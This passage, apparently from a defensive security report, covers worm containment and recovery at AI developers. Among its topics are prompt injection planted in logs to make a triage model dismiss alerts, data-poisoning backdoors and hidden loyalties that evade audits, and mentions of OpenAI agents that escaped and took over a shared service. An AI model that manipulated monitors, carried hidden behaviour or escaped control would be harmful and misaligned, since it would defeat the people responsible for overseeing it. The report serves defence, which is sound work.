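Those odds would be worse against a state that had studied the model. Triage models have to read logs, and intruders can influence what the logs contain. An intruder could put text in a file name or error message telling the model to treat the activity as routine maintenance. Kutscher says Mandiant's testers now use this technique, called prompt injection, to test clients' defences. A company using such a model can reduce the risk by not letting it close certain alerts, such as those from decoys, whatever explanation it finds.

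A model can also make the same mistake as a person, and might well have accepted the innocent explanation that OpenAI's staff accepted in June 2026. If the model learns what is normal from recent activity, an intruder who was already there will look normal.

Companies can measure some of these errors by planting simulated intrusions and counting how many the model dismisses. People could also review a random 5 percent of dismissed alerts, which would reveal common mistakes but have only a 5 percent chance of including any particular alert. Companies should keep the triage model, like the central logs, outside the clusters it monitors.

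### Tips from governments and other companies

Organisations often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. Mandiant found that outsiders were the first to alert the victim in 34 percent of its 2025 cases, while victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent. According to a longform.social summary of Mandiant's report, intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when the warning came from outside, and nine days when the victim found them. Outside warnings tend to come later, which may be partly because well-hidden intruders are harder for victims to find themselves.

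Government agencies and other companies can see evidence that a single victim cannot. An intelligence service may learn of an operation from its planners, and a cloud provider may notice the same unusual login at ten customers. After SolarWinds, Mandia said that the victims did not know they had been breached until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

Secrecy and fear of lawsuits both slow such warnings. US officials told GAO that different levels of classification had made sharing information difficult and time-consuming. Mandia said companies worried about legal liability and their share price. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance among their priorities for AI security. They also want governments to share classified intelligence with AI developers.

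A tip may contain only an internet address and a rough date. To use it, the company needs logs from that date and somebody who can search them quickly. If the tip is classified, the company also needs staff who are cleared to read it. Even then, the recipient may investigate and not find the cause, as happened in the SolarWinds case. Two unexplained reports about the same product should have been treated as much stronger evidence than one.

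### Which signals justify which response

The right response to a signal depends on how often it has an innocent cause and how much of the network an intruder must control to produce it. An odd login has many innocent causes and may involve only one account. After checking a user, an identity system issues a digital pass called a login token, and a forged token has almost no innocent causes. In the SolarWinds campaign, intruders stole the certificates that some victims used to sign these tokens, which let them pose as users without those users' login codes. Unit 42 notes that stealing the certificates implies the highest level of access to the network.

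Treating the whole network as compromised means assuming that an intruder could control any machine or credential until somebody has checked it. The company doesn't need to be certain of an intrusion to do this. If a false alarm would delay research by a week and a missed intrusion would delay it by a year, acting is worthwhile once the chance of a serious intrusion exceeds about 2 percent. After a single ordinary alert, the chance is far lower than that, but after any of the signals in the last group it should be well above 2 percent unless somebody quickly finds an innocent explanation.

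**Take a closer look the same day:**

- an unusual login, or a new device registered for login codes;
- new traffic between two machines, or an unexplained rise in outbound data;
- a build that fails although nobody changed the code;
- a machine that stops sending logs;
- two independent signals from the same machine, which should go to the front of the queue.

**Treat the machine or account as compromised, and look for others:**

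- a login or new device that the account's owner denies;
- the use of a decoy credential, once staff have ruled out their own scanners and agents;
- unknown code running in memory, or a machine whose logs contradict the network's records;
- a specific tip from a government or trusted company that matches the company's own logs.

**Treat the whole network as compromised:**

- forged login tokens, or an administrator account in the identity system that nobody can explain;
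- approved software that does not match its source code, when the build system is the likely cause;
- the same unknown code in zones that should not be able to communicate;
- an unapproved account reading weight files in bulk;
- deleted or altered records in the central log store.

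## Containing the worm

Once a company decides that an alert is real, it has to contain the intrusion, which means stopping it from spreading or doing more harm, before trying to remove it. How quickly the company must act depends mostly on how fast the worm spreads. A simple model from the study of infectious disease describes that spread accurately enough for planning.

### The arithmetic of spread

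Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let *b* be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per minute if all the others were healthy. The infected share grows at the rate *b·i*(1 − *i*). At first almost every machine is healthy, so 1 − *i* is close to 1 and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. Growth slows later because more of the worm's attempts hit machines that are already infected.

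With a doubling time of ten minutes, *b* is about 0.07. In a company with 10,000 vulnerable machines, the model gives these numbers:

| Time since the first infection | Infected machines |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64 |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 930 |
| 2 hours | 2,900 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 7,700 |
| 3 hours | 9,600 |

The outbreak shrinks only if each infected machine infects fewer than one other, on average, before the company cuts it off. A machine that stays connected for *T* minutes infects about *b·T* others, so *T* has to be below 1/*b*, or about 14 minutes in this example. The company can isolate machines faster or lower *b*, for example by segmenting its network. If the worm picks its targets at random and segmentation lets each copy reach only a tenth of them, *b* also falls to a tenth and the limit rises to about two hours and 24 minutes. Segmentation would slow a worm less if it used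 stolen credentials to reach known neighbours.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used this model to ask how fast a defence of the whole internet would have to react. They simulated Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and took about 20 minutes on average to find another victim.

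They compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. To keep the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines after a day, it had to react within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it, so one captured copy is enough to stop all the others. It could meet the same target with a reaction time of up to two hours. Against a worm ten times as fast, keeping infections to 10 percent required blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. Against a worm a hundred times as fast, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

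Filtering works only if the worm's code stays recognisable. If a worm rewrote itself for each target, as one carrying a language model could, defenders might need a new filter every time. Filtering would then be no better than blacklisting, so an AI developer should plan for the shorter limit for blacklisting.

Gaps in the defence also mattered a great deal. When Moore and colleagues put filters in the 100 largest networks, the filters covered 99.7 percent of the routes between the networks with vulnerable machines. But a worm that tried 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines within a day, even if the defence reacted in under a second. One forgotten connection between a company's office and its training cluster could be similarly damaging.

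The exact limits do not apply to a company network. A worm there has far fewer addresses to search, but the company can switch off its own network, which nobody could do to the internet. A stealthy worm might also spread much more slowly. The experimental worm from the University of Toronto and its partners took about five days to reach half of a small network, and a few hours' delay would make little difference against a worm like that.

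### NotPetya and the shipping company Maersk

NotPetya is the best-known case of a state's worm spreading faster than a company could contain it. By the spring of 2017, the attackers had put a backdoor into updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program with about 400,000 customers in Ukraine. On 27 June, the day before a public holiday, they used the backdoor to release the worm.

NotPetya spread inside a network in two ways. It attacked unpatched Windows machines with EternalBlue, the leaked NSA tool that WannaCry had used the month before. It also extracted passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. A single unpatched computer could therefore let the worm into hundreds of patched ones.

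NotPetya waited up to an hour, then restarted the machine and encrypted the records that Windows needs to find its files. It demanded $300 in bitcoin, but paying did not bring the files back. Unlike WannaCry, it had no known kill switch. The security company ESET estimated that about 80 percent of infections were in Ukraine, where the worm hit banks, ministries and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl. The White House later put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

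Maersk, which then carried almost a fifth of the world's container trade, was probably not a target. According to Andy Greenberg's reconstruction for *Wired*, the worm got in through one computer in the company's Odessa office, where a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc. At headquarters in Copenhagen, employees ran through the building telling people to unplug their machines. Disconnecting the global network took more than two hours, and by then the worm had done most of its damage. Disconnecting it also cut off the desk phones, which used the same network.

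The worm disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, and lorries queued outside gates that would not open. Staff took bookings through personal email accounts and WhatsApp. Greenberg reports that the company's security staff had warned about poor segmentation and won approval for improvements, but that Maersk had not made them.

Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It had backups of most individual servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may log in to what. Each of the roughly 150 controllers held a copy of the others' data, so losing any one would have done no harm. The worm wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to England. The company put its losses at $250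 million to $300 million.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with its identity system or with the saved copies of a training run. Several online copies protect against hardware failure, but a worm with administrator rights can delete them all. At least one recent copy needs to be kept offline.

### What to do first

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current advice of NIST, the US standards agency. This third revision of NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, no longer gives detailed instructions, because they change too fast for a fixed document. As an example of such instructions, it cites *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal departments. CISA lists containment steps but does not rank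 them. This section adapts those steps to an AI developer and ranks them, because a developer can rebuild a laptop but cannot recall a stolen model.

**The company should cut outbound traffic from weight storage immediately**, without waiting for a meeting, because at 100 megabits a second a thief could send out a heavily compressed trillion-parameter model in about three hours. This disrupts little, since the storage rarely needs to send anything outside the company. The machines that answer customers have their own copies of the weights and can keep working, but the company should lower their limits on outbound traffic to the normal level.

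**Isolate zones.** In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published guidance on isolating vital systems, which CISA (2026) announced as a joint publication with the FBI and other partners. The guidance is for power companies, water utilities and similar operators, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. In its example, a fictional electricity company isolates itself in five stages. The company blocks remote workers from its control systems, then remote access from its own premises, then every connection with the office network. If the danger grows, it cuts the less important links between control systems and finally isolates them completely. An AI developer could similarly cut off laptops, then cut off the build system, then separate its clusters from one another.

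Isolation works in an emergency only if the company has prepared for it. A training cluster may depend on the office network for logins, clocks or storage, and could crash when disconnected from it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one may miss a dependency. It also considers separation by software settings alone a weak, temporary measure, since an intruder who controls the network equipment can undo it. Better separation may need different buildings and hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts with such requirements because companies cannot add them at short notice.

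**Preserving memory and logs.** Malware such as Duqu 2.0 exists only in memory, so restarting a machine destroys the evidence. Responders should normally disconnect an infected machine, leave it running, and copy its memory and then its disk. They can't do this for a whole cluster, so they need to choose a sample. If each server had two terabytes of memory, copying one server's memory over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes, and copying the memory of 2,000 servers would produce four petabytes of data. A memory copy from a server that runs a model may also contain the weights, so the company has to guard it as closely as the original weights.

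A worm that destroys data is an exception. Someone who switched off a machine during NotPetya's delay lost the contents of its memory but could save its files. If the worm is already wiping other machines, saving the files is usually the better choice.

The worm may have copied every password, key and token on the machines it reached. Responders should isolate the infected machines first, then replace these credentials from clean ones. Otherwise, the worm may steal the replacements too.

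Revoking leaked credentials can take days. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a CISA contractor had published passwords and cloud keys in a public code repository. According to CISA's own account, in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident*, the agency acted "within moments", including by taking its development environment offline. But four days after breaking the story, KrebsOnSecurity reported that CISA was still struggling to invalidate the leaked credentials. The Next Web, reporting on the agency's own review, adds that staff had to write a response plan during the incident. CISA's account is compatible with KrebsOnSecurity's if the agency closed the repository quickly but then had to find every system that accepted one of the keys.

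Responders should **move their discussion off company systems** at the very start, alongside the first step. An intruder with an administrator's account can probably read the company's email and chat, and may see the plan before anyone carries it out. CISA advises responders to phone the users of infected machines instead of emailing them, and not to upload malware samples to public analysis sites, where the attackers may be looking for them. At an AI developer, responders also need to keep the discussion away from company AI assistants that can search messages or transcribe meetings. Phones that log in through the company's identity system are not a safe alternative, and Maersk's experience suggests they might not work.

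CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* helps responders plan the later steps. They enter the techniques the intruder has used, and the tool returns countermeasures from a list of more than 100, each with the preparation it needs and its risks.

### When revoking a token sets off the malware

The poisoned tensorlake package of October 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, shows why the risks and the order matter. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a component that repeatedly uses a stolen GitHub token to look up the account it belongs to. If the victim revokes the token, the request fails and the component runs code supplied by the attackers. Cross had reported that this code deletes the victim's files, while The Hacker News says only that a destructive routine is likely. Earlier Shai-Hulud attacks used the same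 trick.

Responders should stop the malware before revoking the stolen token. Immediate revocation is normally good advice, but here it could trigger the loss of files and evidence on the infected machine. Pausing a virtual machine is ideal because it freezes every program and preserves the memory. A laptop is harder to stop safely because the malware could treat a lost connection as a revoked token, and switching the laptop off saves the files but loses the memory.

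Waiting is also risky, because the attackers can use the token until someone revokes it. One compromise is to remove the account's access to the company's repositories but leave the token valid. GitHub would presumably still accept the token, so this should not trigger the malware. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a five-nation advisory published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, suggests reducing an account's privileges in this way when the company does not want to alert the intruder.

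### Acting at once or watching first

The same advisory, from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, supports watching the intruder before acting. Its list of common mistakes includes resetting passwords, blocking the attacker's servers and cleaning infected machines too early. An intruder with access to the company's whole list of accounts can switch to another password or create a new account. An intruder whose server is blocked can move cheaply to a new one, and the company can then no longer watch the traffic to the old one. The intruder may also hide, or do more damage while there is still time.

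Suppose an intruder has compromised ten machines and the company knows of three. Cleaning those three today would warn the intruder and leave seven still to find, whereas after a week of watching, the company might know of nine and could clean them all at once. An intruder who has been warned can also destroy evidence, as the operators of Duqu 2.0 did once they noticed Kaspersky's response.

Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberately delaying containment to observe an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may use the time to gain more access or reach other systems. They advise asking the legal department before trying it. CISA recognizes reasons both to wait and to act at once, and leaves responders to weigh them.

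How long responders can watch a worm before containing it depends largely on how fast it spreads. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one becomes 64 in an hour, and nothing the responders learn in that hour is likely to be worth the spread. If the worm infects three machines a day, they could watch for an afternoon and probably lose nothing. When a worm spreads by itself, only its operators can react to its discovery, and only if they still have a connection to it.

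An AI developer can combine immediate containment with observation more easily than the dispute suggests. To protect against the worst losses, it can immediately cut outbound traffic from weight storage, perhaps making this look like an ordinary network fault, and lock the saved copies of its training runs. It can then watch the rest of the network for a fixed time, such as four hours, before containing the worm there, or act sooner if the worm reaches a new zone. Without a deadline, responders could keep delaying containment to look for more infected machines.

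### A Saturday at a fictional developer

Suppose an AI developer has 10,000 office computers and general servers. It is training a model on a separate cluster of 16,000 GPUs, and a third group of machines serves customers who together pay $10 billion a year.

**At 09:10**, somebody uses a decoy cloud key that the company planted on a researcher's laptop. The on-call analyst spends 20 minutes checking that none of the company's own scanners or AI agents used it.

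**09:30.** The analyst isolates the laptop, cuts outbound traffic from weight storage and stops all software releases, without needing permission. A scheduled copy to a second data centre fails, but customers notice nothing. The analyst phones the incident lead, who starts a group call outside the company's systems.

At 10:15, investigators find unknown code in the laptop's memory, then on eight more machines, including a build server and three servers in the training cluster. The office and the cluster should not be able to communicate directly, so the company has to treat the whole network as compromised. The incident lead closes the connections between the office, the training cluster and the customer service machines.

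The training run continues for now. With outbound traffic blocked, the worm cannot send the weights out over the network. If it has tampered with the run, the company can discard the day's work and return to an earlier copy. The greater danger is that the worm deletes those copies, so an engineer uses a separate administrator account to make them read-only.

**11:00.** Logs show that the code was running on three machines at 09:00 and on 12 by 11:00, doubling every hour. The investigators count each machine from when it was first infected, because counting from when they found it would mainly measure how fast they were searching. All the infections since 10:15 have been inside the training cluster. At this pace, the worm would be running on nearly 400 machines by 16:00.

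**11:20.** The executive on duty pauses the training run so that the team can isolate servers in the cluster without worrying about crashing it.

**12:00.** The investigators find no trace of the code on the machines that serve customers. The amount of data leaving those machines matches the number of answers they have sent. The executive keeps the service running with tighter limits on outgoing data and agrees in advance to shut down any region where the code appears.

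By 13:30, the team has copied the memory of six infected machines. An analyst finds that the malware checks every minute whether a stolen token still works, so the team pauses or switches off every infected machine before revoking the tokens.

**15:00.** Working from new laptops, staff replace credentials in one operation, starting with those for the identity system and the build system.

**18:00.** The last new infection was at 13:10. If the worm had kept doubling every hour, there would have been hundreds more since then. Tests confirm that no traffic crosses the closed connections. The company treats the worm as contained but leaves the restrictions in place, because a copy could be dormant, as the SolarWinds backdoor was for its first two weeks.

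At $2 an hour for each GPU, the pause in training cost $32,000 an hour, or about $213,000 by 18:00. Stopping the customer service for the same time would have cost about $7.6 million in lost sales. Both figures are rough and leave out the cost of a delayed model or of customers who leave for good. They also assume that the company had an analyst who recognised the signal, a decoy in the right place and an isolation plan that worked. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its escaped agents after the alert of 19 July. A similar delay with a worm that doubled every hour would have multiplied the number of infected machines by more than 40.

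### Who may order a shutdown

Nelson and colleagues recommend that a company's written policy state who may disconnect or shut down equipment. They note that decisions such as shutting down a critical service may belong to its leaders. One way to divide the authority at the fictional developer would be:

| Action | Who may order it | Cost | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one machine or account | On-call analyst, or software | One person's work | A login that the account's owner denies, or use of a decoy |
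| Cut outbound traffic from weight storage | On-call analyst | Late backups and transfers | Any confirmed compromise of a machine or account |
| Close connections between zones | Incident lead | Most research stops | The same unknown code in two zones, or forged login tokens |
| Pause training | Executive on duty | $32,000 an hour | Unknown code in the cluster, or an unexplained change to training code |
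| Stop serving customers | Executive on duty | $1.1 million an hour | Unknown code on machines that hold weights, or unexplained data leaving them |

The analyst has to be able to reach the executive on duty within minutes, even on a Saturday, and that executive needs a named deputy. If only the chief executive can stop the service, the company may be unable to stop it while he or she is on a long flight. Parts of a frontier developer's network are in other companies' data centres, so the developer also needs to agree with those companies in advance what they may disconnect on its behalf.

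Stopping the service is the most expensive step, but it requires less evidence than it might seem to. Suppose a four-hour stop costs $4.6 million, a stolen model would cost the company $500 million, and stopping would prevent half of the thefts under way. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that a theft is under way exceeds about 2 percent. That threshold applies only to theft through the machines being stopped, which is much less likely than an intrusion somewhere in the company. Tighter egress limits provide some of the same protection at almost no cost, so the company should try them first. An outage also harms customers, and a hospital that relies on the model may suffer more than the developer does.

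Restarting a system should be harder than pausing it. One person could have the authority to pause it, but two people should have to review all the evidence and agree before it restarts. OpenAI's worst decision in July 2026 was to resume its tests two days after its agents had taken over a shared service.

### The case against automatic shutdown

If minutes matter, software may need to act before people can. Moore and colleagues concluded that only an automatic defence could stop a fast worm on the internet, and people are especially slow to respond at weekends. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, moving an infected computer to an isolated network or stopping an infected program. Their examples are all small and easy to reverse, unlike shutting everything down.

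False alarms are the first problem with automating any larger response. Even the two-of-three detection rule described earlier would produce about three a day. If each one stopped the fictional developer's customer service for an hour, the company would lose about $3.4 million a day even when there was no intruder.

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. If one use of a decoy key shuts down the service, anyone who controls one laptop can shut it down whenever they like. A state could delay a rival's research this way without a destructive worm. It could also set off the alarm every few days until the staff turned off the rule, and then start the real attack. CISA warns federal agencies to expect aggressive attackers who try to distract or mislead defenders.

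The shutdown system is itself dangerous because it has to be able to disconnect every important machine. An intruder who took it over could use it to sabotage the whole company. An accident could be nearly as bad. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

These objections are strong against a rule that stops training or customer service after one alert, but much weaker against automatic steps that cause little disruption. Cutting outbound traffic from weight storage for 30 minutes does little harm even if the alarm is false. For more disruptive steps, the company can choose triggers that are hard to fake. An attacker who can place the same code in two separate zones, or read weight files in bulk, already has enough access to justify the response.

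The company can also limit how much the software may do alone. For example, the software might isolate up to 100 machines an hour and page the executive on duty when it reaches that limit. The executive would still have to respond quickly, because an outbreak that doubles every ten minutes could pass 100 machines in about 67 minutes. But an attacker who set off the alarm deliberately could take only 1 percent of the company's machines offline before a person looked at the evidence.

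## Removing the intruder and trusting the systems again

A contained worm is still inside the network. CISA distinguishes eradication, which removes malware and its traces, from eviction, a coordinated effort to remove the people behind an intrusion and keep them out. Eradication may be enough for a worm whose creators have lost interest. A state that built a worm to get into one AI developer will probably try again, so the developer has to close every way back in at about the same time.

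### How missed credentials undid a clean-up

Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise in March 2026 led to the LiteLLM breach, is an example of a failed eviction. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, describes what happened. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated build system and took a privileged token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool to code that stole credentials. Aqua contained this within about three hours. Three days later the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

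Aqua had also replaced the credentials over several days instead of all at once. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, an entry in a database of software flaws, points out that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

Replacing every credential is difficult because there are so many. If staff have 2,000 to replace and handle each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time, they have an 86 percent chance of missing at least one. At 99.99 percent, the chance is still 18 percent. The intruder may not have the one they missed, but staff can't assume that. NHI Mgmt Group's *Shai Hulud 2.0 turned CI environments into NHI compromise paths* cites research by Entro Security, which found that some credentials exposed by an earlier Shai-Hulud worm still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public.

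Aqua's commercial products had separate repositories, build systems, credentials and signing keys, and the company found no sign that the attackers had reached them. An AI developer that separates its model storage from its ordinary software in the same way would have much less to clean.

State intruders are also more likely to watch the clean-up. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint government advisory on intrusions mainly at telecoms companies, warns that the intruders often compromise mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. It recommends learning the full extent of their access where possible, then removing all of it at the same time.

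### Finding the extent and cutting the connection

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* is an unusually detailed public plan for removing a state intruder, and it requires the steps to happen in order. CISA wrote it in 2021 for US federal agencies, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

Investigators first decide what belongs to the compromised network. CISA includes every machine, wherever it is, that shares a trust relationship or any account credentials with the affected systems. Investigators then list the credentials the intruder could have taken and trace which systems each one opened. If they can't confirm that every use of a credential was innocent, they should assume that the intruder had the most powerful credentials on the affected server. They also need to save this evidence before cleaning anything.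 IntelFusions relays a warning from Sygnia, which helped Aqua, that the clean-up can erase the records showing whether an attacker used a stolen credential.

The agency then disconnects the network from the internet, for three to five days according to CPS-VO, an online hub for security researchers. The fictional developer that earns $10 billion a year would lose between $82 million and $137 million in sales if its service to customers went offline for that long. It could keep the service running if the machines running it shared no credentials with the compromised network and investigators found them clean. Avoiding the lost sales is a strong financial reason to give those machines a separate identity system before an intrusion.

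Disconnecting an infected machine can do damage. Assured (2025) describes a version of Shai-Hulud that wipes the machine if it finds no way to send out stolen data. If outbound traffic from weight storage is already blocked, responders who suspect such malware should pause infected machines or copy their disks before disconnecting them.

### What counts as a trusted source

Under CISA's rule, staff should erase and reinstall any machine the intruder altered, but may not need to if the intruder only read data there. A worm alters every machine it infects, so the rule would normally require reinstalling all of them. Deleting the visible malware is not enough. CyberScoop reports that a version of Mini Shai-Hulud installs a separate backdoor in the operating system to survive the removal of the poisoned package.

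The company then needs clean software to reinstall. Sygnia worked on cases in which Shai-Hulud's victims had published poisoned packages to their customers and also used them internally. A rebuilt machine could therefore have restarted the infection by installing the company's own software. IntelFusions reports that Sygnia found this danger in real cases, but does not report that any victim reinfected itself. AI developers could easily face the same danger, because they write much of the software on their clusters themselves.

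The company can trust a source if the intruder could not have changed it, or if it matches a record the intruder could not have changed. An offline backup made before the earliest possible date of the intrusion qualifies. So does an operating system downloaded on a new laptop, if its fingerprint matches one obtained from the supplier by another route. The company's own programs qualify once people have reviewed the source code, including the packages it depends on, and built it on clean machines.

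Several things that look trustworthy do not qualify:

- **The latest backup** may contain the worm. It can still supply documents and customer data, but the programs should come from somewhere else.
- **A valid provenance record** can come with a malicious package, as in the TanStack attack. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid records.
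- **A version label** can be moved. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the labels that Trivy's attackers had redirected. Aqua recommends requesting code by its full cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if the code does.

Restoring a machine from an old backup also restores old flaws, so staff should install the missing patches before reconnecting it. It makes sense to start with a few new machines that have never been connected to the old network. Staff can set up a new identity system on them, then a new build system, and use those to rebuild everything else.

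### Keys, firmware and the wait afterwards

Sygnia warns that some types of credential keep working after a replacement is issued, until somebody revokes them separately. It also recommends a central record of which credentials staff have dealt with, because otherwise two teams may replace the same key and both miss another.

CISA requires two resets of the master key that a Windows network uses to sign login tickets, because Windows continues to accept the previous key after a change. The second reset must wait until the first has reached the whole network. Staff should create new software signing keys only after rebuilding the machines that will use them. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates after the Mini Shai-Hulud infection, but a new certificate would have been no safer than the old one if the build server using it had still been infected.

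If the company suspects a state, it should also check firmware, the software built into a device that runs before or beneath the operating system, because malicious firmware survives a complete reinstallation of that system. Kaspersky reported in 2015 that a hacking group it called Equation could reprogram the firmware of hard drives. The IC3 advisory recommends comparing fingerprints of the firmware, both on disk and in memory, with the manufacturer's known-good ones. For network equipment, CISA recommends reloading clean firmware even if the check finds nothing.

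Checking firmware is a big job for an AI developer. If a cluster has 2,000 servers, each with eight GPUs, eight network cards, a motherboard and a remote-management controller, staff have 36,000 components to check. Malicious firmware might also pass the check by returning the fingerprint of the clean version. The company could reload firmware everywhere, examine a sample of components with outside equipment, and replace any that behave oddly.

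CISA allows the company 60 days after reconnecting its systems to further tighten administrator accounts. The company should watch for the intruder's return for much longer than that, since intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted more than a year on average. Attempts to log in with revoked credentials can help reveal a return, because each comes either from a forgotten program, which staff can find and update, or from somebody who stole the credential.

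### What a fingerprint can show about a model

CISA's plan has no steps for model weights or training runs. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked response plans for AI security incidents third among their most cost-effective priorities, so they think much of this work still needs to be done.

The easiest part is checking whether a stored weight file has changed. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a one-terabyte model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a second file that matches the first. Checking a model of that size at two gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes.

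A match means only that the file is the same as when the company recorded the fingerprint, so it does not rule out earlier tampering with the training data or code. The check will also pass if the intruder changed the weights and then replaced the recorded fingerprint. The company therefore has to keep the record somewhere the intruder cannot write to. The fingerprint is only 64 characters long, so it can be kept on paper in a safe. Malware can also make the checking program report a false match, so staff should run the check on a clean machine.

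The company can protect the training process by recording fingerprints of the data, code, settings and each saved copy of the model as training proceeds. The fingerprints show whether anything changed later, but not whether somebody approved a malicious change at the start.

The company can also repeat part of the training on clean machines and check whether this produces the same next saved copy of the model. Repeating a randomly chosen 5 percent of the run would probably expose sabotage that affected most of the run, but would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching a single altered step. Training on thousands of chips rarely gives exactly the same result twice, so a small alteration could look like normal variation.

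### Looking for hidden behaviour

Examining the finished model is less reliable than checking its files. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue. If the cue appeared in one request in a billion, a test of a million ordinary requests would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

Planting such a behaviour may not take much access. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that the number hardly depended on the size of the model. An intruder could add 250 documents with a few minutes of write access to a training dataset. However, the backdoor in the study only made the model produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

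The evidence on finding hidden behaviour is mixed. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, without access to its weights or training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover hidden objectives but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. The paper also reports that tests of a model's answers alone can miss a loyalty that appears in few situations.

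*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a tool for auditors who, like a company after an intrusion, do not know what they are looking for. The signal was stronger for some planted behaviours than for others and, in the paper's words, "a clean result is not a proof of absence". An attacker who knew about the tool might also be able to evade it.

Unlike these outside auditors, a developer has the training data and may also have a copy of the model from before the intrusion to compare with the suspect one. It should run the tests, because a positive result would show that the model had been tampered with. A negative result should count for much less than good evidence that the intruder never had write access to the data, the code or the weights.

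### Go back, start again or carry on

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. After an intrusion, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint, restart training from the beginning, or continue with the model it has.

Suppose the fictional developer, whose 16,000 GPUs cost $768,000 a day, is on day 60 of a 90-day training run. Investigators think the worm reached the cluster on day 50.

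| Choice | Extra computing cost | Delay | Tampering that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | None | Any |
| Return to the day-50 checkpoint | $7.7 million | 10 days | Changes made before day 50, if investigators have the date wrong |
| Train again from the start | $46 million | 60 days | Changes to the data or code that nobody has found |

If releasing a secretly altered model would cost the company $500 million, returning to day 50 is worthwhile once the chance that someone altered the run after that date exceeds about 1.5 percent. Starting again costs another $38 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of tampering before day 50 exceeds about 8 percent. These thresholds leave out the cost of delay, which could easily exceed the cost of computing. A 60-day delay is longer than the six weeks Anthropic accepted in November 2026.

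The date of entry matters most in this calculation, and it is often uncertain. The median dwell time Mandiant reported for espionage was 122 days, longer than the training run in this example. An intruder who had been in the company for that long might have reached the cluster before training began, in which case no checkpoint would be safe. Restarting training would not help until staff had checked the data and code, because the same poisoned data would probably produce the same backdoor. If an older model had written some of the data or scored the answers, they would have to check that model too.

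CISA's rule for machines is a reasonable starting point for models. If reliable logs show that the intruder could only read files in the cluster, the company can continue the training run. If the intruder could change them, it should go back to a checkpoint saved before the intrusion. When the evidence is unclear, the company can move the run to rebuilt machines and continue provisionally while staff investigate and repeat parts of the earlier training. This wastes some computing power if they find tampering, but avoids most of the delay if they don't. During the investigation, the company should not release the model or use it to produce training data, and it must be willing to discard it.

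### If the weights are already gone

The company should first find out how much of the file the thief has. If a transfer that would take 13 days stops after five, the thief has about 38 percent, which is unlikely to work as a model without a lot of repair. The thief may come back for the rest. Changing the weights without affecting the model's answers, a technique that Brown and colleagues studied, might make any pieces stolen later unusable with the earlier ones. The technique is untested against a real thief, but the company has little to lose by trying it.

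After a thief has taken the whole model, the company can still protect what the thief needs to use it well, such as the software that runs it and the methods for improving it. If those were on the same machines, the thief probably has them too.

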